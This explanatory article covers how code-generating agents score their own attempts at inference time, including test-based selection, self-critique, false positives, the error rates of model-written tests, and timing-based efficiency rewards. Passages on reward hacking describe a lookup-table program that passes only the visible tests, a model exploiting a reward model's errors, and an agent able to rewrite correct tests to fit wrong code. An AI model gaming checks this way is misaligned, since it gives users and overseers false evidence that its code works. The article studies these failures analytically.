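# Rewards from execution and self-critique in code-generating agents at inference time

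## What it means to reward a code agent without training it

A code-generating agent is a language model connected to tools that let it write, run and revise programs. Many such agents grade their own attempts as they work. After each attempt, the agent runs the program on some tests, may measure its running time and memory use, may ask the model to criticise the result, and turns this feedback into a number called an inference-time reward. Inference is the stage at which a model produces answers, after training has set its weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour). The agent uses the reward to decide which attempt to keep, which to develop further, or what to show the model before the next attempt, all without changing the weights.

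### The loop on one small task

One of the 164 hand-written Python problems in the HumanEval benchmark is to return the sum of the odd elements in even positions of a non-empty list of integers, counting positions from zero. The problem comes with three examples: [5, 8, 7, 1] should give 12, [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] should give 9, and [30, 13, 24, 321] should give 0. It was hard for the models of its day. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) estimated that a single program from their 12-billion-parameter Codex model had a 0.17 chance of passing.

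Suppose an agent can run the first two examples as visible tests while it works, and the evaluator keeps the third as a hidden test to judge the final program. The agent's first program adds up every odd number in the list. It returns 13 and 15 instead of 12 and 9, so it scores 0 out of 2 on the visible tests. The returned values, along with any error messages and runtime and memory readings, are the execution feedback. The agent adds this feedback to the prompt and has the model generate a critique, which identifies that the code ignores positions. If the prompt also requests a grade at the end of the critique, that grade is a self-critique score. The second program adds up the elements in even positions. It returns 12 and 9, which scores 2 out of 2, and the agent submits it.

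The submitted program is wrong because it never checks whether the elements are odd, and it returns 54 on the hidden test. A wrong program that the tests or the critic accepts is a false positive. False positives cause much of the difficulty with inference-time rewards.

The reward is dynamic in the sense that the agent computes it separately for each attempt, from the results of running that attempt. In some systems, the tests used to judge the attempts also change. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that writes its own unit tests before the program. In round t, it runs the current code C_t on the current tests U_t to get a report, E_t = Execute(C_t, U_t). After a failure, it may revise the code, the tests or both, so a perfect result in round four may be based on different tests from a failure in round one.

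### Choosing with a reward and training with one

The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, where it names the signal that trains a model, so its use here can mislead. In their survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), Wei, Zhang and colleagues separate the two uses by what the reward changes. Leaving out the extra terms that keep training stable, reinforcement learning looks for new weights θ that raise the average reward of the programs y the model writes:

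θ_new = argmax over θ of E[R(y)], with y drawn from the model with weights θ

Search at inference time holds θ fixed and looks for a good program among those the model has written for one problem:

y_chosen = argmax of R(y) over y_1, …, y_N

Once the agent has its program it can throw the reward away, and the next problem meets the same model as before.

The same test result can guide a coding agent through one task or help train its model. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that works on a GitHub issue by writing a patch, running the tests, reading the error messages, criticising its own output and revising. During this process, the feedback affects only one episode. If the developers later collect the successful and failed runs and fine-tune the model on them, the same feedback changes how the model behaves on future tasks.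 "Without training" therefore describes how the feedback is used, regardless of its source.

When the model's weights are fixed, selection can only return a program the model actually wrote. Feedback in the prompt helps by changing what the model is likely to write next, but a method that the model never produces under any prompt stays out of reach. Fixed weights also limit the effect of a misleading reward to one answer. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) describes a method that does update the model during testing, using agreement between program behaviours as the reward. According to the paper, such updates can reinforce a wrong consensus and carry the error beyond the current problem.

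### Outcome rewards and process rewards

An outcome reward scores a finished program by what it does. In its plainest form it is an indicator, which Yu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Through Execution*, write as

R_outcome(y) = 1[correct]

The value is 1 if the answer y is correct and 0 if it is not. In practice an agent cannot evaluate correctness, so it checks whether y passes the tests it has, as the agent above did. The indicator is also coarse. *SWE-RM* (2025), a paper on software-engineering agents, points out that unit tests often cannot separate two attempts that both fail or two that both succeed. Yu and colleagues give the example of a sorting routine that takes time proportional to n² on a list of n items but passes every test, so it gets the same value of 1 as a routine that takes time proportional to n log n.

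A process reward scores intermediate steps. For an answer built in T steps s_1, …, s_T, the same paper gives

R_process = Σ (t = 1 to T) PRM(s_t | s_1, …, s_{t−1})

A process reward model (PRM) is a separate model trained on labelled examples to judge each step given the steps before it. An outcome reward model is trained to predict whether the finished answer is correct. Both predict quality without running any code.

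The sum in this formula is one of several conventions, and the choice can change which solution ranks higher. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the step scores instead, treating each as the probability that the step is correct. If every step scores 0.9, a ten-step solution beats a three-step one under the sum (9.0 to 2.7) but loses under the product (0.35 to 0.73), because each further step adds a chance of error.

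In mathematics, a step is usually a line of reasoning. In Outcome-Refining Process Supervision (ORPS), Yu and colleagues' method for code generation, a step is a whole round of reasoning, code and execution feedback. The model that wrote the code also supplies the process score, so there is no PRM to train.

### Picking one program out of many

Researchers usually report results as Pass@1, the share of problems solved by the one program finally submitted, with hidden tests as the judge. It belongs to a family of measures, Pass@k, which count a problem as solved if any of k programs passes. To estimate Pass@k for a problem, an evaluator draws n programs, counts the c that pass, and computes

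Pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that a random handful of k contains no correct program. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n.

The gap between Pass@1 and Pass@k is the most an inference-time reward can gain by choosing among k programs. A version of Codex that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on standalone functions solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one program per problem. With 100 programs per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of problems. Reaching 77.5% requires an oracle that already knows the tests used for judging. When the researchers instead submitted the program with the highest average log-probability per token, they solved 44.5%. For a further 33% of problems, the sample included a correct program, but this method selected an incorrect one.

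Best-of-N draws N independent programs and submits the one with the highest score, commonly the number of tests passed. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) has the model write M tests for each of N candidate programs, pools all N × M tests, runs every candidate on every test and keeps the candidate with the most passes. According to the paper, this rule is useful only if the pooled tests are sound enough and distinguish good programs from bad ones.

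Beam search applies the reward earlier than best-of-N. At each round, the agent keeps the K best partial attempts and extends only those. A bad score can therefore do more harm, because it can eliminate an approach before the agent has developed it, rather than just one good candidate at the end. Wei and colleagues report that imperfect rewards can misdirect a search so badly that additional attempts lower accuracy.

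Pass@1 keeps its meaning only if the agent has no access to the hidden tests. An agent that runs those tests while it works effectively has the oracle. MBPP, another set of short Python problems, has three tests per problem, and a common setup puts one in the prompt and withholds the other two.

### A short history

The contrast between outcome and process feedback comes from work on mathematics. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first thorough comparison, on grade-school problems. The two kinds of feedback led to similar rates of wrong final answers but different rates of faulty reasoning. The best model trained on final answers alone made a reasoning error in 12.4% of its correct solutions, against 3.8% for a model trained and selected with process feedback. Six months later, Lightman and colleagues used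 far more human feedback on harder, competition-style problems and found that process supervision also improved final answers more than outcome supervision did. Their process reward model, trained on 800,000 human labels of individual steps, reached 78.2% on a subset of the MATH benchmark by choosing among many sampled solutions. Later work, which *LeanPRM* (2026) reviews, reduced the need for human labels by estimating a step's quality from how often sampled continuations reach the right answer.

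An early way to avoid human labels for code was to have the model write the tests. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2022) runs every sampled program on every generated test, groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests, and scores each group by the number of programs times the number of tests passed. In its toy example, "return the square of a number", two programs pass the same three tests and a third program passes four. CodeT selects the pair, which scores 6 against the third program's 4, even though the third program passes more tests. The method assumes that wrong programs rarely agree with each other by chance. It raised Pass@1 on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8% for the strongest Codex model, and researchers still used it as a baseline in 2026.

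Two papers in 2023 had models repair their own code. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) had a model run its code, explain it in plain language and revise it, with no further training. Accuracy rose by up to 12% where unit tests were available and by 2–3% on a database-query benchmark that had none. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) turned the score into text by having the model write a short reflection on the cause of each failed attempt, which the agent then added to the next prompt. They measured the effects of tests and reflection separately on 50 hard Rust problems, of which GPT-4 alone solved 60%. Reflection without tests lowered this to 52%, because the agent could not tell when to stop and damaged working code. Tests without reflection left it at 60%, and using both raised it to 68%.

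ORPS, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025, combines these lines of work. It adapts the step-by-step scoring used in mathematics by basing the scores on code execution, and it uses beam search to pursue several approaches to a problem at once.

### What running a program can establish

Code suits this approach because a computer can check a good part of it. Uesato and colleagues paid people to judge reasoning steps because they had no reliable program to do it. An agent that has just written a function can run it within seconds and see whether it crashes or returns a wrong value. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) states that a learned judge predicts whether a step is right and can be gamed, whereas a programmatic check tests the step directly.

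A set of unit tests is a limited programmatic check. It consists of K pairs of an input i_k and an expected output o_k, and a program P passes when P(i_k) = o_k for every k. Passing shows that the program is correct on those K inputs, but gives only partial evidence about its behaviour on others. HumanEval had 7.7 tests per problem on average. A later version, HumanEval+, adds about 764 more for each problem, and *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that these substantially reduce false positives. Some programs do not fit this format at all. Shinn and colleagues list functions with random output, functions that call outside services, and code that runs in parallel.

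The Reflexion experiments also measured the effect of false positives, which are wrong programs that pass the agent's self-written tests. On HumanEval, 1.4% of the programs that passed were wrong, and Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 91.0%. On MBPP, 16.3% were wrong, and Reflexion lowered GPT-4's score from 80.1% with a single attempt to 77.1%. A bad test that rejects a good program does less harm, because the agent gets another turn and may notice that the test is at fault, whereas a false positive ends the loop with a wrong program.

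The program that omitted the check for odd numbers was an honest error. A different program could also score 2 out of 2 by using a lookup table that returns 12 for [5, 8, 7, 1], 9 for [3, 3, 3, 3, 3], and nothing useful for any other input. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Most discussion of it concerns training. *VeriGate* (2026), for example, describes how a model optimised against a learned process reward can come to exploit the reward model's systematic mistakes. A model with fixed weights can't learn to do this, but an agent that generates many attempts and keeps the highest-scoring one will still keep the lookup table if it appears. Running the code does not prevent this, because the lookup table gives the right answers on the two inputs the agent can see. Yu and colleagues argue that grounding the critique in execution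 does prevent it, since a model cannot inflate its reward without getting better results when the code runs.

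## Choosing the tests that decide correctness

Running a program shows what it returns on a given input, but to score that result, an agent needs tests that specify what the program should have returned. A user or benchmark can supply the tests, the model can write them, or the model can write many and a filter can remove the bad ones.

### Three sources of tests

Supplied tests take human effort to write. In the CodeT paper, Chen and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect users of a coding assistant to provide tests for every problem. Good tests can be hard to get even for well-known problems. The competition site Codeforces keeps its official tests private, so *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) relied on submitting model-written programs to the site by hand to learn whether they were correct. When supplied tests are faulty, they usually have gaps that let wrong programs pass. On small benchmark problems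 they rarely reject a correct program, because a reference solution already passes them.

Model-written tests need no human effort but take a lot of compute. CodeT gives the model the function's header and description, followed by the start of an assert statement, and the model fills in an input and an expected output. Chen and colleagues drew 100 such samples per HumanEval problem and kept up to five tests from each. Running these tests on 100 candidate programs takes up to 50,000 test runs per problem. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) describes using the same budget on HumanEval+ but only 20 samples on LiveCodeBench, where longer problems make tests take more compute to generate. The most common fault in model-written tests is a wrong expected output, which makes them reject correct programs.

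Filtering the tests requires either a program already known to be correct or a large pool of candidate programs to compare, and it may discard most of the tests. The remaining tests can still miss some cases, or reflect the same misunderstanding as the programs they check.

Two rates describe how well a set of tests works. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of competition problems, defines the true positive rate (TPR) as the share of correct programs that pass and the true negative rate as the share of wrong programs that fail. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong programs that pass. If a program must pass every test, adding a test can only lower the FPR or leave it unchanged, but a single test with a wrong expected output can bring the TPR close to zero.

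### What a pass is worth

Suppose a model's programs for some task are correct with probability p. A randomly drawn program is both correct and accepted with probability p × TPR, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p) × FPR. The precision of the tests is the share of accepted programs that are correct:

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

If p is 0.3, 300 of 1,000 programs are correct. Tests that accept every correct program (TPR = 1) and one wrong program in ten (FPR = 0.1) pass those 300 along with 70 of the 700 wrong ones, so their precision is 300/370, or 0.81. On a harder task with p = 0.05, the same tests pass 50 correct programs and 95 wrong ones. Their precision drops to 50/145, or 0.34, which means most of the programs they accept are wrong.

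Equivalently, a pass multiplies the odds that a program is correct, p/(1 − p), by TPR/FPR, which is 10 in this example. Reaching a precision of 0.95 at p = 0.05 would require a factor of 361, so the tests could accept only about 0.3% of wrong programs.

Drawing more programs does not help with this. Suppose the agent keeps sampling until a program passes, up to N attempts. Let a be the chance that any one program passes, which is the denominator of the formula. Then the chance that the agent submits a correct program is

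precision × (1 − (1 − a)^N)

The second factor is the chance of finding any passing program, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor stays the same because every draw comes from the same model and is run against the same tests. At p = 0.05, one attempt gives a correct submission 5% of the time and a wrong one 9.5% of the time. Ten attempts raise these rates to 27% and 52%, and a hundred raise them to 34% and 66%. To do better on this task, the agent needs better tests, feedback that raises p, or other evidence for choosing among the programs that pass.

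### The ceiling in practice

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling on HumanEval+ and on MBPP+, the similarly extended version of MBPP. They sampled at least 200 programs per problem from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. They accepted programs that passed the original benchmarks' short test suites, then used the much longer extended suites to check which of those programs were correct. The models included GPT-4o, the Llama 3.1 family and Cohere's Command models.

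Weaker models produced more false positives, and the relationship with single-program accuracy was close to linear across model families. For some models, even unlimited sampling could not match one attempt by GPT-4o. This happens whenever

P_strong(correct) > P_weak(correct | passes the tests)

Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well. The precision formula explains at least part of the trend more simply, since a lower p means lower precision even with the same tests. Much of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests.

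The researchers also read ten of the false positives. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it converted decimals to integers. It passed the original tests because they contained only integers. Others failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

A wrong program that reaches the user can do more damage than no program, so Stroebl and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct submission, nothing for no submission, and deducted between 0 and 8 points for a false positive. They assumed computing was free. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on the number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, and with a high enough penalty it was zero. Across the penalties they tried, the best limit was often below 10. It was higher for the Code Llama and Command models, whose false positives increased more slowly with more attempts.

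More attempts lowered the score because the tasks differed in difficulty. The model solved the easy tasks within a few draws, so later draws went mostly to hard tasks, where p was low and a pass was more likely to be false. Precision on a single task stays constant however many programs the agent draws, but average precision over a set of tasks gets worse. Current models have a much higher p on HumanEval than 2024 models did, but the same arithmetic applies on any task hard enough to lower p. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) starts from this result and proposes measuring a checker's errors first, then using them to set the number of samples, the number of checks and the acceptance threshold.

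### How often model-written tests are wrong

The tests in these experiments accepted some incorrect programs but never rejected a correct one. Stroebl and colleagues left model-written tests for later work, warning that they could also reject correct programs and might widen the gap between weak and strong models. Measurements from 2026 show that such false rejections are very common.

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 2,464 programs for the HumanEval problems, of which 1,560 passed the full HumanEval+ tests and 904 failed. Each model they studied then wrote one test suite per problem from the description alone. Suites by four Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, accepted only 19–42% of the correct programs, though they rejected at least 94% of the wrong ones. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1's suites accepted 36% of the correct programs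 and Claude Opus 4.8's accepted 44%. Across four versions of the prompt, the acceptance rate for a 14-billion-parameter model ranged from 29% to 51%, so even with the best wording its suites rejected nearly half of the correct programs.

Reasoning before writing the tests helped one of the two stronger models. On a sample of 80 problems, the share of correct programs accepted by Opus 4.8's test suites rose from 49% to 79%. For GPT-5.1 the share fell from 39% to 32%, though the researchers conclude only that reasoning did not improve its tests.

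Most of the rejections came from wrong expected outputs. In a separate run with the 14-billion-parameter model, 70% of the suites ran normally but contained an assertion that the benchmark's reference solution failed, while 9% crashed. One such assertion rejects every program that behaves correctly on that input. As a result, the suites that accepted the reference solution rejected at most about 5% of the other correct programs, and the rest rejected nearly all of them. On a problem with a bad suite, an agent that requires a perfect score will accept either no program or one that makes the same mistake as the test.

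*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) compares each expected output in LLM-generated tests with the results of programs that a benchmark had accepted, using only inputs on which all those programs agreed. Across two small Qwen models and two sets of problems, 28–59% of the expected outputs matched. The accepted programs confirmed only 3–12% of complete test suites.

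Fewer measurements address whether the tests are too weak. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) examines 261,566 tests by Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. Only 0.06% contained an assertion that is always true, and another 7.2% had no assertion, so a program could fail them only by crashing. On average a test rejected 37% of the generated programs, but most tests rejected either few programs or most of them. The paper interprets the strict tests as covering edge cases, but some probably have wrong expected outputs, which would also make many programs fail.

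A wrong test does the most harm when the program contains the same error. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) examines repairs to code that stopped working after a software library changed. A model that misread the library's release notes tended to write tests based on the same misreading. On 23 tasks, tests by Qwen3-8B let through 13% of the model's own wrong first-step repairs, while tests by a separate "blind" writer let through 3%. Switching to a different model family did not help by itself. On average, tests let through 16% of wrong repairs when one model wrote both the tests and the repair, and 19% when the two came from different models.

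The misunderstanding can also start with the task description. *Verification Trap* (2026) reports that when a description contained a false premise, models wrote fewer correct programs and their tests exposed fewer of the wrong ones. With 64 candidates per problem, the false premise also widened the gap in accuracy between test-based selection and an oracle choosing from the same candidates. The same difficulty also occurs with newer models in agents that work inside whole software projects. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that the correct human implementation passed test suites by Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and two other models in only 30–56% of cases.

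### Selecting by agreement

CodeT gets useful information from unreliable tests by not requiring any program to pass all of them. As an invented example, suppose the model writes four tests for the earlier task, summing the odd elements in even positions. Three are right: [5, 8, 7, 1] should give 12, [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] should give 9, and [1, 2, 3] should give 4. The fourth expects 7 for [4, 1, 3] instead of 3, because it wrongly includes the even number 4 in the sum. Correct programs pass three tests, but programs that never check for odd numbers pass all four, so both a perfect-score rule and a simple count of passes select a wrong program.

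Chen and colleagues call a test like the fourth one "toxic", meaning that a generated program passes it but the reference solution fails it. CodeT can still select a correct program despite such a test if enough programs are correct. With six correct programs and three that skip the check, the correct group scores 6 × 3 = 18 and the wrong group 3 × 4 = 12. With three correct programs and six that skip the check, the scores are 9 and 24, and CodeT selects a wrong program.

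One HumanEval task was to check whether all the numbers in a list are below a threshold. A group of 30 programs mishandled the boundary but passed 226 of the generated tests, while the correct group passed only 218. CodeT still ranked the correct group first because it was larger, with 61 programs.

The expected outputs add information even though many are wrong. In the same paper, Chen and colleagues compared CodeT with a method adapted from DeepMind's AlphaCode that ignores the expected outputs. It runs the programs on the generated inputs, groups them by what they return, and picks from the largest group. The strongest Codex model reached a Pass@1 of 55.1% on HumanEval with this method and 65.8% with CodeT. The way an agent combines the test results also matters. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compares CodeT with simple pass-counting on the same programs and tests. CodeT was better by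 6.1 percentage points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 3.7 points at 3 billion and 3.4 points at 7 billion.

With only 10 tests per problem instead of hundreds, CodeT still gained 9.5 points on HumanEval, about half of its full improvement. Test quality also matters. Two weaker Codex models scored 2 to 4 points higher with tests written by the strongest Codex model than with their own, and two models from other developers scored 6 to 16 points higher. Together with the result from *Accepted but Wrong*, this suggests that an agent gains little from a different test writer unless that writer is more capable.

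The method assumes that wrong programs are diverse, but often they are not. With one Codex model, CodeT failed to rank a correct program first on 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems even though the candidates included one. Chen and colleagues traced about 20% of these cases to causes such as ambiguous descriptions, missing corner cases and missing import statements. In the rest, the model had misunderstood the problem, so its wrong programs agreed with each other. The gains were also small on hard problems. On CodeContests, a benchmark of competition problems, CodeT raised Pass@1 from 0.7% to 2.1%, although 13.9% of the problems had at least one correct program among 1,000 samples. If no test separates a correct program from a wrong one in the same group, CodeT may return either.

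### Filtering and repairing generated tests

Systems can also select tests by agreement. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) describes a system that first generates several versions of each test and looks for the answers they agree on. Separately, the model writes candidate programs and critiques its own work on them. The system then runs the programs on the tests and discards tests the programs don't support. This needs no reference solution, but if most programs share a mistake, the filter may keep tests that match it. *TDD-Agent* lets the model choose whether to revise the code or the tests, and suggests strengthening the tests after a success. Here too, nothing outside the model prevents it from changing a correct test to fit a wrong program.

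A program already known to be correct is a much stronger filter for test suites. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* discarded every suite that the reference solution failed. The share of correct programs rejected fell from more than half to 5% or less, but only 5–39% of the suites remained, depending on the model.

The researchers repaired most of the discarded suites by running the reference solution on each test input and replacing any wrong expected output with the value the solution returned. For the 14-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of usable suites from 21% to 69%, and the usable suites still rejected about 95% of wrong programs. The model had therefore chosen informative inputs and made its mistakes in working out the expected outputs. The suites that still failed contained tests for errors that the problem description did not require the program to raise.

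The low rejection rates partly reflected similarity between the tests and the programs. The original programs came from Qwen models, and when the researchers switched to correct programs from other model families, the filtered and repaired suites rejected 6–16% of them. A bigger limitation is that the method needs a correct solution, which an agent working on a new problem does not have. The method is more practical when the task is to speed up or reorganise a function that already works, because the old version can supply the expected outputs.

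With enough checking, generated tests can come close to official ones. *AutoCode* (2025) presents a system for people who set programming competitions. Among other steps, the system generates several versions of the programs that validate inputs and check answers, then tests them to find the most reliable version of each. On 720 problems with 33 submissions each, its verdicts agreed with the official ones 98.7% of the time, with a false positive rate of 1.3% and a false rejection rate of 1.2%.

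The table below applies the precision formula to these measurements and holds the two rates constant as p changes, which is probably optimistic for hard tasks. The FPR for Mistral-7B is calculated from the precision that *Judging Is Not Enumerating* reports for its suites.

| Tests | Source of the rates | TPR | FPR | Precision at p = 0.3 | Precision at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | Assumed | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
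| Mistral-7B, unfiltered | Chen and colleagues | 0.05 | 0.027 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, unfiltered | Chen and colleagues | 0.42 | 0.034 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, repaired | Chen and colleagues | 0.96 | 0.054 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Competition tests, filtered | *AutoCode* | 0.99 | 0.013 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

The Mistral-7B suites reject 97% of wrong programs but also 95% of correct ones, so a pass only doubles the odds that a program is correct. A high rejection rate for wrong programs is therefore poor evidence of a suite's quality unless someone has also measured how many correct programs pass. Repairing the suites lets many more correct programs pass but does little to catch the wrong programs they miss. At p = 0.05, about half of the programs that the repaired suites accept are still wrong.

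### What supplied tests were worth in ORPS

Yu and colleagues ran ORPS both with tests that the model wrote and with tests from the benchmarks, so their results show how much the source of the tests matters. The paper's headline figure is an average Pass@1 improvement of 26.9%. The main results table covers five models on three benchmarks, which gives 15 comparisons with plain chain-of-thought prompting, where the model reasons through the problem and then writes a program. Across these comparisons, the average difference matches the headline figure, in percentage points, only for the runs with benchmark tests. For the runs with model-written tests, the average difference is about 9.0 points.

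Best-of-N without benchmark tests gains 8.9 points by the same calculation, so with model-written tests ORPS had almost no advantage over it on average. Yu and colleagues report that ORPS did slightly worse than best-of-N on the simple problems in MBPP. But on LBPP, a set of 162 harder problems written by experienced competitive programmers, ORPS improved faster than best-of-N as the number of candidates increased.

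The benchmark tests averaged only 5.1 per problem on LBPP, 6.5 on HumanEval and 3.0 on MBPP. Even so, they raised the score of ORPS with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 59.9% to 77.8% on LBPP and from 79.9% to 96.3% on HumanEval. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to better feedback, which is plausible given the high error rates of model-written tests.

The scoring may also explain part of it. The paper defines Pass@1 as the share of solutions that pass all test cases and describes no tests held back from the search, so the same tests apparently guided ORPS and scored its final programs. If so, the search had access to the oracle, and any program that passed the tests during the search would count as correct, even if it was a false positive. Stroebl and colleagues warn about this arrangement. They would not have detected the false positives they found if they had used the original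 HumanEval and MBPP tests for both selection and scoring.

Access to the tests does not explain the whole result. LDB, a method that repairs code using a debugger's record of intermediate values, had the same access and used the same Qwen model, but solved 35.8% of LBPP, less than half of what ORPS solved. It is unknown how much of the 26.9 points would remain under hidden tests. The 9.0-point average is more relevant to a user who has no tests to supply.

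## Turning runtime and memory into a score

A model trained only to write correct programs often writes slow ones. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition problems, rewarding only correctness. With one attempt per problem, it solved 43.5% of held-out problems, but its program was both correct and fast enough to rank in the faster half of human solutions on only 18.0% of them.

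To prefer faster programs, an agent has to test them on inputs large enough to reveal differences in speed, run them on an isolated machine, repeat the measurements, scale the results against a reference and combine them with correctness. Most of the detailed evidence on these steps comes from studies that train models. An agent with fixed weights faces the same measurement problems, but some findings about reward formulas apply only to training.

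### What to measure

Each common measure of time or memory leaves something out.

| Quantity | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | Time from start to finish | How much of the delay came from other processes |
| CPU time | Time the processor spends on the program | Time spent waiting for a disk or network |
| CPU instructions | Instructions the processor executes | Differences in cost, since fetching data from main memory can take hundreds of times longer than an addition |
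| Page faults | Times the program touches a block of memory that the system has not yet mapped for it | Reuse of memory the program already has |
| Peak memory | The most memory in use at any moment | How long the program holds it |
| Memory integral | Memory in use, added up over the run | Whether a gain came from less memory or a shorter run |

The two memory totals at the bottom of the table can rank programs differently. A program that holds 100 MB for ten seconds and one that holds 500 MB for two seconds both have a memory integral of 1,000 MB-seconds, but only the first can run on a machine with 256 MB free.

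In ORPS, Yu and colleagues record CPU time, instructions, mispredicted branches and page faults. They also measure the code's length, count the nodes in its syntax tree, and score the complexity of its control flow in two ways. They do not record peak memory. Each test has a 512 MB memory limit and a five-second timeout, so a program that peaks at 20 MB and one that peaks at 500 MB both stay within the memory limit, and only the page-fault count might distinguish them.

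The number of page faults tracks memory use only in simple cases. With the usual 4-kilobyte pages, a program that fills 400 MB for the first time causes about 100,000 faults. But a program that keeps requesting a small block and returning it to the operating system can cause just as many without holding much memory.

### Choosing inputs that separate programs

Tests written to check correctness usually have inputs too small for measuring speed. Ignoring constant factors, the n² sorting routine from earlier does about three times the work of the n log n one on 10 items, and about 750 times the work on 10,000. On 10 items both finish almost instantly, so the measured time is mostly overhead.

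Chambon and colleagues found this problem in CodeContests. On the problems they used for training, correct human solutions took 0.088 seconds per original test on average, and 95% of the runs finished within 0.145 seconds. The researchers model a measured time as

measured time = true time × (1 + proportional noise) + fixed noise

Fixed noise comes from sources such as scheduling delays and does not grow with the workload, so it matters most on short tests. Suppose two programs take 80 and 100 milliseconds, and each measurement has normally distributed fixed noise with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. One measurement of each program then puts them in the wrong order 39% of the time. With inputs that take ten times as long, the true times are 800 and 1,000 milliseconds and the error rate falls to about 0.2%. Matching that error rate with the small inputs would require averaging 100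 measurements of each program.

Chambon and colleagues had a model write Python programs that generate larger inputs, including some near each problem's limits. They ran human solutions already known to be correct to get the expected outputs, and kept a set of inputs only if at least two of those solutions agreed on every output. The new speed tests took 0.334 seconds on average, and the slowest 5% took at least 1.3 seconds.

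Even these tests did not produce a useful timing signal for every problem. The researchers required the middle half of a problem's test durations to span at least 30% of the median. The original tests met this standard on at most 3.8% of problems, and the new ones met it on 48.2%. With the same speed-ranking reward, a model trained on problems that met the standard wrote programs that were both correct and among the fastest 30% of human solutions 16.1% of the time, compared with 9.1% for a model trained on problems that did not. When timings hardly vary, a speed score mostly adds noise, and an agent would do better to leave it out.

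An agent working on a new problem has no verified human solutions. It can still generate large inputs, time its passing candidates on them, and check whether their outputs agree, although programs that share a mistake will also agree.

### Isolating the machine

The same program can appear much faster or slower when it is run again. Chambon and colleagues repeatedly timed unchanged programs on the machines they used for training, and ranked each program's times against those of human solutions, with 0 as the fastest and 100 as the slowest. Over 425 reruns on 23 problems, the gap between a program's best and worst positions averaged 41.2 percentile points and reached 73.7. The standard deviation was about 11 points, so most reruns moved a program much less than the full range, but a shift of that size can still carry it across a cut-off such as the fastest 30%. The researchers took these measurements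 outside the training loop and expect timings to vary more under the full workload. They also cite an earlier result from PIE, a dataset of program optimisations, in which identical code appeared to run 1.91 times faster.

They could not correct the timings afterwards. Using 36,660 pairs of measurements, they tried four formulas for converting times from the training machines into times from an isolated service. All four predicted held-out times less accurately than guessing the average.

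The isolated service runs each test on reserved processor cores, with 1 GB of memory and a ten-second limit. A program's position varied by about 3 points between repeated measurements, while strong and weak solutions were 47 points apart on average. The service's speed still drifted over time, so old and new timings of the same programs did not match. A linear correction raised the rank correlation between stored and fresh timings from 0.54 to 0.96.

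Drift matters when an agent compares a program from its first round with one from its fifth. Repeating a measurement averages out random delays, but all the repeats in one session share the same drift. Retiming both programs, alternating between them, is safer than relying on a stored runtime for the old one.

Timings from different machines should not be compared either. When the isolated service failed to return a result, Chambon and colleagues sometimes ran the test on a training machine instead. They accepted that machine's result for correctness, but they recorded successes on speed tests as timeouts because the local time might be misleadingly fast.

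The way an agent combines its timings also affects how noisy the score is. In a simulation, one program was about 20% slower than another. On short tests with about 100 milliseconds of fixed noise, checking which program met a time limit on every test identified the faster one only about 55% of the time. Counting the tests on which each program was faster worked clearly better, because one bad measurement could affect only one test.

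### Scaling against a reference

Saving one second means little on a task that takes an hour and a lot on one that takes two seconds. Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, a method for training models to write faster code, deal with this by giving each task a plain baseline program and an expert reference. If these take T_b and T_r seconds and the candidate takes T_c, its efficiency is

E = (T_b − T_c) / (T_b − T_r), limited to the range from 0 to 1

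With a baseline of 10 seconds and a reference of 2 seconds, a candidate that takes 4 seconds saves 6 of the 8 seconds that the reference saves, so it scores 0.75. The score is reliable only when the gap between the baseline and the reference is large compared with the timing error. If the baseline takes 2.1 seconds and the reference 2.0, an error of 0.05 seconds in timing the candidate changes its score by 0.5.

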